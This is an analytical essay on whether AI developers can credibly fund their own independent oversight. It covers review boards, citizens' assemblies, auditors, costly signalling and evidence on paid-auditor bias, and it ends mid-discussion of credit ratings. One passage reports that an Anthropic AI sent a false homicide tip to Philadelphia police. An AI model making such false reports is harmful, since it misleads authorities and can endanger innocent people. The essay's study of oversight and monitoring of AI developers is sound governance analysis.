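# Company-funded independent oversight of AI: can one developer start it credibly, and will competitors follow?

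## What it means for an AI company to fund its own outside governance

Some companies that build advanced AI pay outsiders to review their conduct, advise on it or, more rarely, decide parts of it. An organisation that does this from outside the company's management is a company-funded governance body. It may be a panel of lawyers who rule on individual cases, a team of engineers who test models, or several thousand members of the public who discuss a question online.

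A developer (a company that trains and releases AI models) might offer to pay for such a body and let it criticise the company in public and overrule it on a short list of questions. The offer is hard to trust because the developer will probably write the rules, pick the first members and pay their fees, which gives it several ways to end up with a body that agrees with it. But the developer also holds the models and the test results, so an overseer it shuts out won't see much, and it's not obvious who else would pay. Even a sincere offer may not last if no competitor accepts something similar, because the developer loses customers to its rivals when the overseer delays a release.

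These problems became practical in the second half of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called for models to improve more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours (Landemore and Tang, 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). No federal law requires either company to act on that. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious federal proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them. California has moved faster. It passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025 and now has to choose how to implement it (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Washington has a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed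 in late September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though it remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are to choose and hire their own external safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also designing a standards body of their own, though Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

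### Five forms

The definition above is narrower than the usual notion of an AI ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses that term for any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. One of its examples is Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leadership. A committee of employees answers to the managers it advises, so it doesn't count as outside governance. The paper also describes an external version, in which the company and the board are separate legal entities with a contract between them.

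A standing review board takes up cases one after another. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two of the board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), urge AI developers to set up a similar body. A public deliberation brings together ordinary people, usually to discuss one question. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes several that AI companies have run since 2022.

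A trust or foundation that appoints directors chooses some of the people who can replace the chief executive, but it does not judge particular decisions. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester with ongoing access to a developer's systems, close to what an employee has.

An industry-wide body sets standards or organises tests for several companies, which share the cost. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan for such a body, which would operate without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, states that who may join was still undecided in September.

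| Form | Example | Payer | Members | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing review board | Meta's Oversight Board decides whether disputed posts stay up. | Meta | Outside experts, including lawyers | Binding on single posts, advisory on the rest | 2019 |
| Public deliberation | Meta's Community Forum asked people about harassment in virtual reality. | Meta | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Advisory | 2022 |
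| Trust that appoints directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fills seats on Anthropic's board. | Anthropic | Trustees on one-year terms | Its appointees hold a board majority | 2023 |
| Embedded evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside testers employee-like access. | The developer under test | Technical specialists | Inspect and report | Pledges of September 2026 |
| Industry-wide body | Three developers plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Coordinate testing before release and incident reporting | Launch hoped for by early 2027 |

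Two existing bodies, the Oversight Board and Anthropic's trust, hold powers that a company can't simply ignore. But the Oversight Board's binding rulings concern posts, and the trust acts only through the directors it appoints, so neither can itself stop a developer from releasing a model. The auditors due by 31 December will resemble embedded evaluators if they get lasting access to the systems, but will be closer to ordinary consultants if they get only a few weeks and some documents.

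### Choosing citizens by lottery

A citizens' assembly is a group picked by lottery to mirror a population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. One Project's *How to Make AI* compares these assemblies to voluntary juries. Selection by lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually adjust the draw to match the population on age, sex, region and similar traits.

The adjustment matters because the people who accept an invitation are rarely typical. Suppose organisers invite people at random and 1,000 accept, 400 of them over 65, in a country where 20% of adults are that old. For an assembly of 100, the organisers would draw 20 names from the 400 and 80 from the other 600. Each older volunteer then has a 5% chance of a seat and each younger one about 13%, and the assembly ends up with the right share of older people. Quotas can correct only for differences that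 the organisers measure. If people who already worry about AI are more likely to accept, they will be overrepresented unless the organisers ask about that too.

Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, describes a 2024 case in which organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers in Taiwan to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements that used generative AI. They then chose 447 people who statistically matched the wider population and put them at tables of ten. AI served only as a facilitator, and a participant had to persuade the other nine people at the table before an idea went further.

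Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, argued early on for choosing citizens at random to help govern AI. Part of the method's appeal is that polls leave much unanswered. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites polling in which 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 63% favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards can catch up. But Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polling gives only a broad indication of how people might judge competing proposals. Someone who wants regulation may want licences, liability for damage, or an outright ban, and may reconsider after hearing the drawbacks of each. A citizens’ assembly lets people hear those drawbacks. It doesn't determine who writes the question, though, so a company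 could recruit a perfectly representative sample of the population to discuss something the company doesn't much care about.

Developers also use the word "democratic" loosely. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that AI companies mean by it: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of its profits, and public influence over decisions about it. A free chatbot widens use but gives the public no influence over those decisions. Public influence can even reduce access, since people may well decide to restrict some systems.

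### Advice, rulings and law

Each body's mandate sets out the questions it may take up and its powers over them. The company commits in advance to carry out the body's binding decisions, but it may decline recommendations. Binding power alone is a poor basis for ranking bodies, because a binding vote on trivia is probably worth less than advice on whether to release a model, if the company has to publish both the advice and its answer. Yoshino and Lemos ask the company to respond publicly to both decisions and recommendations.

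Even a binding decision applies only to companies that agreed to it. Under self-regulation, companies write and police their own rules, while laws also cover companies that never agreed to them. Anthropic acknowledges this limit, writing that industry alone should not govern a technology moving this fast and that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law.

Some arrangements combine the two. An industry runs and funds a self-regulatory organisation to set and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. American brokers have the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Austin argues that FINRA works only because of that supervision, and that the planned authority for AI has no such supervisor and is unlikely to get one.

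It remains unclear how voluntary the American system is. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as resting on the public's trust that enormous companies will police themselves. The article also reports that, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents and remedying the harm was "not optional". The president had endorsed voluntary oversight only weeks earlier.

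Governments can also use their purchasing to give a citizens' body more influence. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a randomly selected council choose a small set of model constitutions, the documents that state which values a model should follow. Only developers that adopted one of them could win federal contracts. The council would then have some influence even over a developer that had never promised to listen to it.

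### Independence, legitimacy and effect

People who argue about these bodies often fail to distinguish whether a body is independent, whether it is legitimate, and whether it changes anything. A body can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Independence means that members can reach a conclusion the company dislikes without suffering for it. Under Yoshino and Lemos's fairly demanding test, the company must be unable to claw back funding or penalise members for their decisions, and the body must control its own membership. They also count the power to make binding decisions as part of independence. It seems clearer to treat that power separately, because a critic without any power may still be fully independent.

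A body is legitimate if the affected public has good reason to accept its right to decide. For Austin, governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council quickly failed on legitimacy. Schuett and colleagues recount that it met heavy resistance over some of its members and that Google shut it down one week after announcing it. The council had no time to show whether it was independent.

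Expert independence and democratic legitimacy don't guarantee each other. A tester with no ties to a developer may be right about what a model can do but have no standing to decide how much danger the public should accept. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are suited to questions about values and acceptable risk, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. For emergencies, Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits in advance and that officials act within them. This division is sensible, but someone has to decide which questions are technical. Whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on test results and partly on how much risk is tolerable,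 so a developer that treats it as an engineering question denies the public a say in how much risk to accept.

Outside governance has an effect if it changes how the company behaves. In a summary of work by Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warns that online participation can engage people without giving them real influence unless an institution commits to acting on the results.

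Expert boards have the same problem. Axon, which makes tasers, had an outside ethics board on policing technology for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations suggest that the members were independent, but their mandate hadn't ensured that Axon consulted them before the announcement, and each member could resign in protest only once.

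Weak independence can also reduce a body's effect on other companies. In the essay with Tang, Landemore argues that evaluators cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government, when the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they use. If that is right, a developer that keeps control of its overseer to limit the cost loses much of the benefit its funding might have brought, because competitors who distrust the overseer have little reason to slow down in response.

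## Why a company would pay for oversight, and when outsiders should believe it

A developer that pays for its own overseer also gives up some control, and it probably has more than one reason for doing so. Outsiders can't see those reasons, but they can see when the company acts, which questions it hands over, and how it behaves after a ruling goes against it.

### Six motives

| Motive | Behaviour to expect if this motive dominates |
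|---|---|
| Winning trust from customers, staff and investors | The company publicises the body and lets it publish criticism, because an overseer that only praises convinces few people. |
| Sharing blame for hard choices | The company hands over decisions that will anger someone either way, and points to the body when complaints arrive. |
| Answering value questions it has no standing to settle | The company changes its models to fit the answers, including answers it dislikes, and keeps asking after press interest fades. |
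| Heading off regulation | The company announces the body while a bill is moving, cites it in lobbying, and loses interest once the bill dies. |
| Raising rivals' costs | The company lobbies to make the scheme compulsory, in a form it already meets. |
| Binding its own future leaders | The company writes the commitment into legal documents that successors can't easily change, even if few people notice. |

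The motive companies admit most readily is wanting to be trusted. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, claims significant progress towards its charter but "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report's evidence is still mostly Anthropic's assessment of itself, with closing commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Ovadya: Controlling AI via allotted bodies* (2023) describes Aviv Ovadya appealing to the same motive when he tried to persuade the major AI companies that public deliberation would set boundaries around AI and give them credibility they needed. Investors may care too. The Just Security article *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, cites a study of 52 listed American companies in which those with formal accountability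 structures for societal risk had less volatile share prices. That may only mean that steady companies have time to build such structures.

Laboratory experiments give the blame motive some support. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame*, people could choose a fair allocation, choose an unfair one, or delegate the choice, and a punishment option measured whom participants held responsible. Delegating did shift the blame, and the chance to shift it was a strong motive to delegate. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the decision maker kept the choice but could have a spokesperson announce it. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair allocation that the spokesperson had announced. If this carries over to companies, a developer that wants to avoid blame would do better to hand over the decision than to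 have a panel present one it has already made. The blame motive would then push towards real delegation, though only on questions the company is glad not to decide. These were small games among individuals, so they are weak evidence about a large company and its public.

Safety tests can't answer some questions about values, such as when an AI system should criticise public figures, which OpenAI asked in its 2023 call for proposals on democratic input. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* argues that even well-intentioned companies get such decisions wrong when they make them alone, because they have blind spots and are in a hurry. A company that wants an answer and a company that wants cover would both put this question to the public. Afterwards, the company that wanted an answer would have to change its model, while the other would only need something to cite.

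A company trying to head off regulation wants no new rules, while one trying to raise rivals' costs wants rules that hurt its competitors more. Anthropic's record doesn't fit the first motive very well. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass in California, New York and Illinois. He also proposes mandatory third-party testing of models above a certain computing threshold, with government power to block a release. This fits the second motive, since a developer that already pays for outside testing loses less when everyone has to. But a company that sincerely feared the technology would behave the same way. One partial check is whether it supports rules stricter than its own current practice. OpenAI's early record was harder to interpret. Democracy Technologies, an online magazine, pointed out in 2023 that the company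 had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive repeatedly asked for regulation.

Founders may also distrust their successors, or themselves under pressure. Amodei worries that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants AI companies to have more separation of power than private firms usually have. Only this motive gives a company a reason to prefer oversight it can't escape.

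### The case for company funding

The usual argument has three premises: legislation is slow, only the company has the access and the money, and a working example teaches others.

Amodei compares policymakers to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei argues that in that time AI could go from barely useful to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. Yoshino and Lemos accept the comparison and call the mismatch in speed structural. By the time legislators have responded to one generation of a technology, companies have moved on to the next, so even good laws need to be supplemented by an institution that can act faster.

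The premise is true of Congress so far, but Amodei's list of state laws shows that some legislatures can act within a couple of years. Those laws mainly require disclosure, which Amodei now considers too little. Still, part of the delay is political, and a company that lobbies against a bill can't fairly cite the delay as a reason to trust its own scheme. Amodei, Yoshino and Lemos all want voluntary oversight in addition to law.

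AI companies have an advantage in access that nobody else can quickly match. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, finds that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. A developer could also put a question to a large part of humanity within a week. Landemore notes that OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and argues that no government or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. But CNAS also expects voluntary information-sharing with the government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more burdensome. Voluntary access is probably least reliable when the overseer would find something bad, and in that case only a law can compel it.

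The need for money is a weaker argument, because an overseer could get it from any funder. The Just Security essay proposes an industry-wide public interest fund, modelled on the universal service funds that helped extend internet access, so that no single company's withdrawal could end the work. Persuading or forcing companies to pay into it would take time, so one company's money is the fastest source, and the essay accepts that oversight paid for by one company is better than none. Its author, like Yoshino and Lemos, has served on a board that Meta pays for, which is a reason to discount that view slightly, though all three ask for stronger terms than most developers currently accept.

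Other companies can learn from a first oversight scheme only if they can study it. Yoshino and Lemos argue that when an institution is open about its structure and how it makes decisions, others can see what works. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the related possibility that a well-intentioned technological leader could use its position to create a norm. Anthropic's trust is hard to learn from in this way. Yoshino and Lemos call it innovative but complain that it operates in near-total opacity and that its governing agreement is not public, so a rival that wanted to copy it would have to guess at the terms. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023. They similarly concluded that companies should disclose, without being asked, how they meet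 their public commitments, in a form that others can verify.

These premises make a decent case for letting a company start, but they don't show that it should remain in charge. Landemore's plan for a global deliberation reflects this by having companies supply the infrastructure for the first round and governments later provide official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results. The United Nations would make sure that the technology companies did not end up owning the process they started.

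### The case against

In its critique of OpenAI's 2023 grants for public deliberation, Democracy Technologies asked whether anyone would trust an oil company or a car manufacturer to fund a process on regulating its own industry. Even if the company never interferes, it has a stake in the outcome. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small organisations that test AI models can also come to depend on regular contracts from one developer, and that some assessors hold equity in the companies or receive bonuses linked to their performance. Experiments on paid auditors in other industries suggest that the worry is justified.

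Some evidence also supports the oil comparison. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises research on news coverage of large AI events. The researchers identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, and found AI companies using techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This research concerns influence over public policy, so it is better evidence of what companies want than of what a well-protected overseer would do.

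The comparison is also much stronger for some mandates than for others. An oil company that paid citizens to design a carbon tax would deserve suspicion. If it paid an outside inspector who could shut down its own rigs, the public might reasonably ask who appoints the inspector, but would have less reason to object to the idea. The magazine Democracy Technologies makes a similar distinction. It would find company experiments "a lot more credible" on internal matters, such as asking users and employees whether OpenAI should outsource the labelling of toxic content to cheap labour in Kenya. A company has every right to restrict itself, but the magazine argues that rules for a whole industry need a parliament or government behind them, and that a company process on such rules looks like a new form of lobbying.

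Leaving oversight entirely to the state is also a problem, because the state may have its own interest in the outcome. Austin recounts that President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against AI companies if they tried to slow development. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The public may agree. In a poll Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. But an overseer independent of government must also be independent of the companies, so this supports diversified funding at least as much as company funding.

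Critics also object that the payer chooses the questions. Democracy Technologies noticed that OpenAI's suggested topics left out transparency, copyright in training data and resource use, the issues on which the company faced the most criticism. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy, when it could have asked how to develop those systems democratically. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, thinks AI labs tend to hand over questions they find a nuisance and keep the ones central to profit, such as who decides on a new release and who gets the money. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* lists the labs' control of the agenda and the advisory status of the results among the limits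 of the labs' experiments.

A developer could answer this by letting the body choose its own subjects within a broad mandate. Few developers have an obvious commercial reason to do that, so the offer would be informative. Farrell also warns against general cynicism. Many people who work on these projects are sincere and have to fight hard for resources inside their companies, because their work doesn't visibly add to profit. But their sincerity doesn't give them control over the agenda.

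### Ethics washing

A company can also gain credit before anything changes. Critics call this ethics washing, which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. The paper quotes an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which people at ethics events routinely described ethics as the self-regulation needed to stave off government. The fear is that voluntary steps will pre-empt a law, either by weakening it or by preventing it. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) recalls a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company acted, but avoided any responsibility for a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people and blamed the British government for the lack of a legal basis for sharing it.

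Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. In 2024 the site's articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Word counts don't measure a company's conduct, and safety is real work at an AI lab. But anyone checking a developer's claims for washing should now look mainly at its safety promises.

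Elettra Bietti, in a chapter of *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), explains why internal ethics bodies achieve little. They depend on company funding and senior management's approval, so they can hardly start a campaign for red lines on AI in policing or credit scoring. Bietti also thinks it is a mistake to dismiss all such work as a front. The criticism of internal bodies applies less to an external body with secure funding and a right to publish, unless the company has excluded those subjects from the body's mandate.

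Wagner's remedy is a set of minimum conditions for a serious scheme. The scheme must involve outsiders early and regularly, have external independent oversight, explain its decisions, and keep to a stable list of standards. It must also not use ethics as a substitute for human rights, and must make clear what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. A properly independent company-funded body would help to provide the external oversight Wagner calls for, so it makes little sense to reject every such body as washing.

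Writers disagree about whether washing requires bad intent. A test of behaviour is more practical for judging a developer. By that test, a company is washing if it advertises a commitment and doesn't act on it, whatever its executives intended. But behaviour takes time to observe. A company gets praise as soon as it announces oversight, and the first ruling it dislikes may be years away. Outsiders who have to decide before then can only judge the terms of the offer.

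### When an offer is evidence

A costly signal is an act that shows a company is sincere, because a less sincere company would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth 10 to any developer, in sales, recruits and goodwill. Accepting oversight costs a sincere developer 4, since it has to pay fees, wait for reviews and occasionally change a decision. It costs an insincere developer 15, because the overseer would block or expose things the developer plans to do.

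The sincere developer gains 10 − 4 = 6 by making the offer. The insincere one would get 10 − 15 = −5, so it makes no offer. Anyone who sees the offer can conclude that the developer is sincere.

Suppose the company can cancel the scheme at will. An insincere company can then collect the credit, behave well while little is at stake, and close the oversight body before the first expensive ruling. Its cost falls to 6, so it gains 10 − 6 = 4. Both sincere and insincere companies now make the offer, so outsiders can't use it to tell them apart.

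That result assumes that outsiders always give the full credit of 10. Wary outsiders might instead give credit in proportion to their confidence, so that 60% confidence is worth 6. Suppose they initially think half of all developers are sincere. If every developer made the cancellable offer, confidence would stay at 50% and the credit would be worth only 5, less than the insincere developer's cost of 6. Insincere developers would therefore drop out until only two thirds of them made the offer. Out of 100 developers, 50 sincere and about 33 insincere ones would then make it, so 60% of the offers would be sincere and the credit would be worth exactly 6. The cancellable offer would thus raise outsiders' confidence from 50% to 60%, whereas a binding offer would raise it to 100%.

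The size of the budget matters less than one might expect, because a $50 million fee costs both companies the same amount and so mostly shows that they are rich. The gap between 4 and 15 comes from the mandate, meaning what the overseer can block or publish. Paying in advance still helps, because the company can't later threaten to cut off the money.

An offer of oversight is weaker evidence of sincerity when the company has more to gain from being believed. If being believed were worth 20, perhaps because the company was about to sell shares or a strict bill was close to passing, the insincere developer would gain 5 even from the binding scheme. And if oversight cost even a sincere developer more than 10, no company would offer it, so a refusal would not be evidence about the company's sincerity.

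CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make a signal costly. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, bear a cost at the start that it can't recover, commit to instalments that fall due later, or bear an upfront cost that it may recover over time. For a company-funded body, these could be, respectively, a public promise to obey rulings, an endowment, access for evaluators that the company must keep providing, and research that makes models easier to inspect. Instalments seem particularly useful for oversight, because outsiders can see whether the company keeps meeting them.

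Amodei presents Anthropic's legislative proposals, and the money it intends to put behind them, as first steps "to signal our seriousness". By the test above, the money is weak evidence of seriousness. Support for mandatory testing is better evidence because Anthropic couldn't cancel a law once it passed, though a company hoping to burden its rivals might support the same law.

### Mixed motives

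A selfish motive doesn't make a commitment worthless. The sincere developer in the example also wants the 10 it gains from being believed. Without that gain, it would have to bear the cost of 4 out of conviction alone, and fewer companies would do that.

A developer with a bad motive for funding oversight can protect the public better than one with a good motive, if it can't easily undo the arrangement. Suppose one developer sets up a body purely to stop a bill. It puts ten years of funding in an irrevocable trust, which means it can't take the money back, and signs a contract to obey the body's rulings on releases. If the bill then fails, the developer no longer has any use for the body, but the body keeps its money and powers. Now suppose a second developer has a founder who cares deeply about safety and appoints a panel that the company's directors can dissolve by a simple vote. When the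 founder leaves, the panel lasts only as long as the next chief executive finds it convenient.

Anthropic has already faced a version of this test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. From 2023 to 2025, the policy included a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. Just Security reports that the pledge virtually disappeared in the February 2026 revision. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company may well have been sincere in 2023, but it largely dropped the pledge because of competition, the most predictable reason for wanting to do so.

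A company has a fair argument for keeping some freedom to revise its safety commitments. Amodei writes that a fixed list of safety requirements is very likely to put 95% of the compliance effort into items that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. Voluntary frameworks are easier to correct than laws but also easier to weaken, and a company under pressure may not be able to tell whether it is correcting a commitment or weakening it. An outside body could help if the company needed the body's consent to loosen a commitment but could tighten one alone. Yoshino and Lemos ask for something close to this when they insist on standards "beyond the company's power to change out of day-to-day convenience".

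## How payment affects an overseer's judgement, and ways to separate the two

An overseer can usually guess what the company paying for the oversight would like to hear, and the company controls things the overseer wants, such as the next contract. Evidence from other industries suggests that this is enough to change findings, even if the company never tells the overseer what to conclude. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India.

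### Influence without instructions

The company usually picks its overseer. If it can choose among several evaluators and one is known to be lenient, the lenient one gets the work, and the findings become more favourable even though no evaluator has changed its judgement. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) see clear precedent in other fields for auditors being compromised because the audited party selected, paid or employed them.

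An overseer probably wants to be hired again, often for more than one kind of work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An honest audit therefore put more than twice the audit fee at risk. Even AI evaluators that charge nothing, such as a charity that refuses company money, have a reason to soften their findings, because they need the developer's goodwill to see its next model.

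Control of an overseer's staff also affects its judgement. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the American aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. The Boeing employees who did this work were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. Brundage and colleagues report that, in an internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

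The company also decides what the overseer sees, so an overseer can report honestly on all of it and still miss a problem. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other industries had some way to get confidential information. AI evaluators mostly depend on what the developer chooses to share. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely if ever saw training data and rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model.

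Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work for a developer next year has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the evaluator's funding is secure.

### The Gujarat experiment

Proving that payment causes leniency is hard, because companies that choose different auditors also differ in other ways. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that avoided this problem. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the pollution regulator.

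The scheme worked badly despite the safeguards it already had. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that cheated. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

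The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
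- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. That is a modest fall, enough to move a plant from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 42nd percentile. But the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most harshly, made most of the reductions.

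Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under the two systems, so it didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This result bears on an older argument by Bazerman and others, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat the same firms reported much more truthfully when the incentives changed, which is encouraging for anyone designing an overseer.

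Higher fees alone don't seem to explain the result. Auditors in the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but doing the work properly cost them an estimated 26,000 more, and they could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

The researchers tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Non-experimental evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped in the second year. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. With repeat readings but no random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known for leniency. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor may not measure at all. A developer that copies only the central pool shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

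### Drug trials

Medicine has far more data on paid research but weaker evidence about cause. The best-known summary is a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The 2012 version pooled 48 studies that compared industry-funded research on drugs and devices with other research. It found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a treatment, about 66 of every 100 industry-funded ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* adds that the industry-funded studies were less likely to find harms. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical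 Science* reports that the 2017 update, which took in 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, reached the same or similar results.

The industry-funded trials didn't score worse on the usual checks for risk of bias. One explanation for the gap is that their data didn't justify their conclusions. If so, AI oversight could have the same problem, and a reader who checks only whether an evaluator followed sound methods would miss it.

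The review can't show that funding caused the difference. Companies choose which treatments to put through expensive trials, and they may choose the ones most likely to work. They also choose what to compare them with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind may not reveal that a competitor's drug is better. The figure of 1.32 combines the effects of these choices with those of any slanted judgement. The pattern also isn't universal, since six of 11 studies on surgical research found no link between sponsorship and positive results.

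Nutrition research gives a starker but smaller example. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among its 35 interventional studies, none of the 16 paid for entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. If funding made no difference, chance would put all seven in the second group less than 1% of the time. But the 19 include studies with some industry money, so the comparison doesn't show whether partial company funding is safer than full funding.

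### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, much as a developer would pay for a safety review. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how this arrangement affects ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, the comparison avoids much of the selection problem in the drug studies. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams within one agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the difference in accuracy predicted later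 downgrades.

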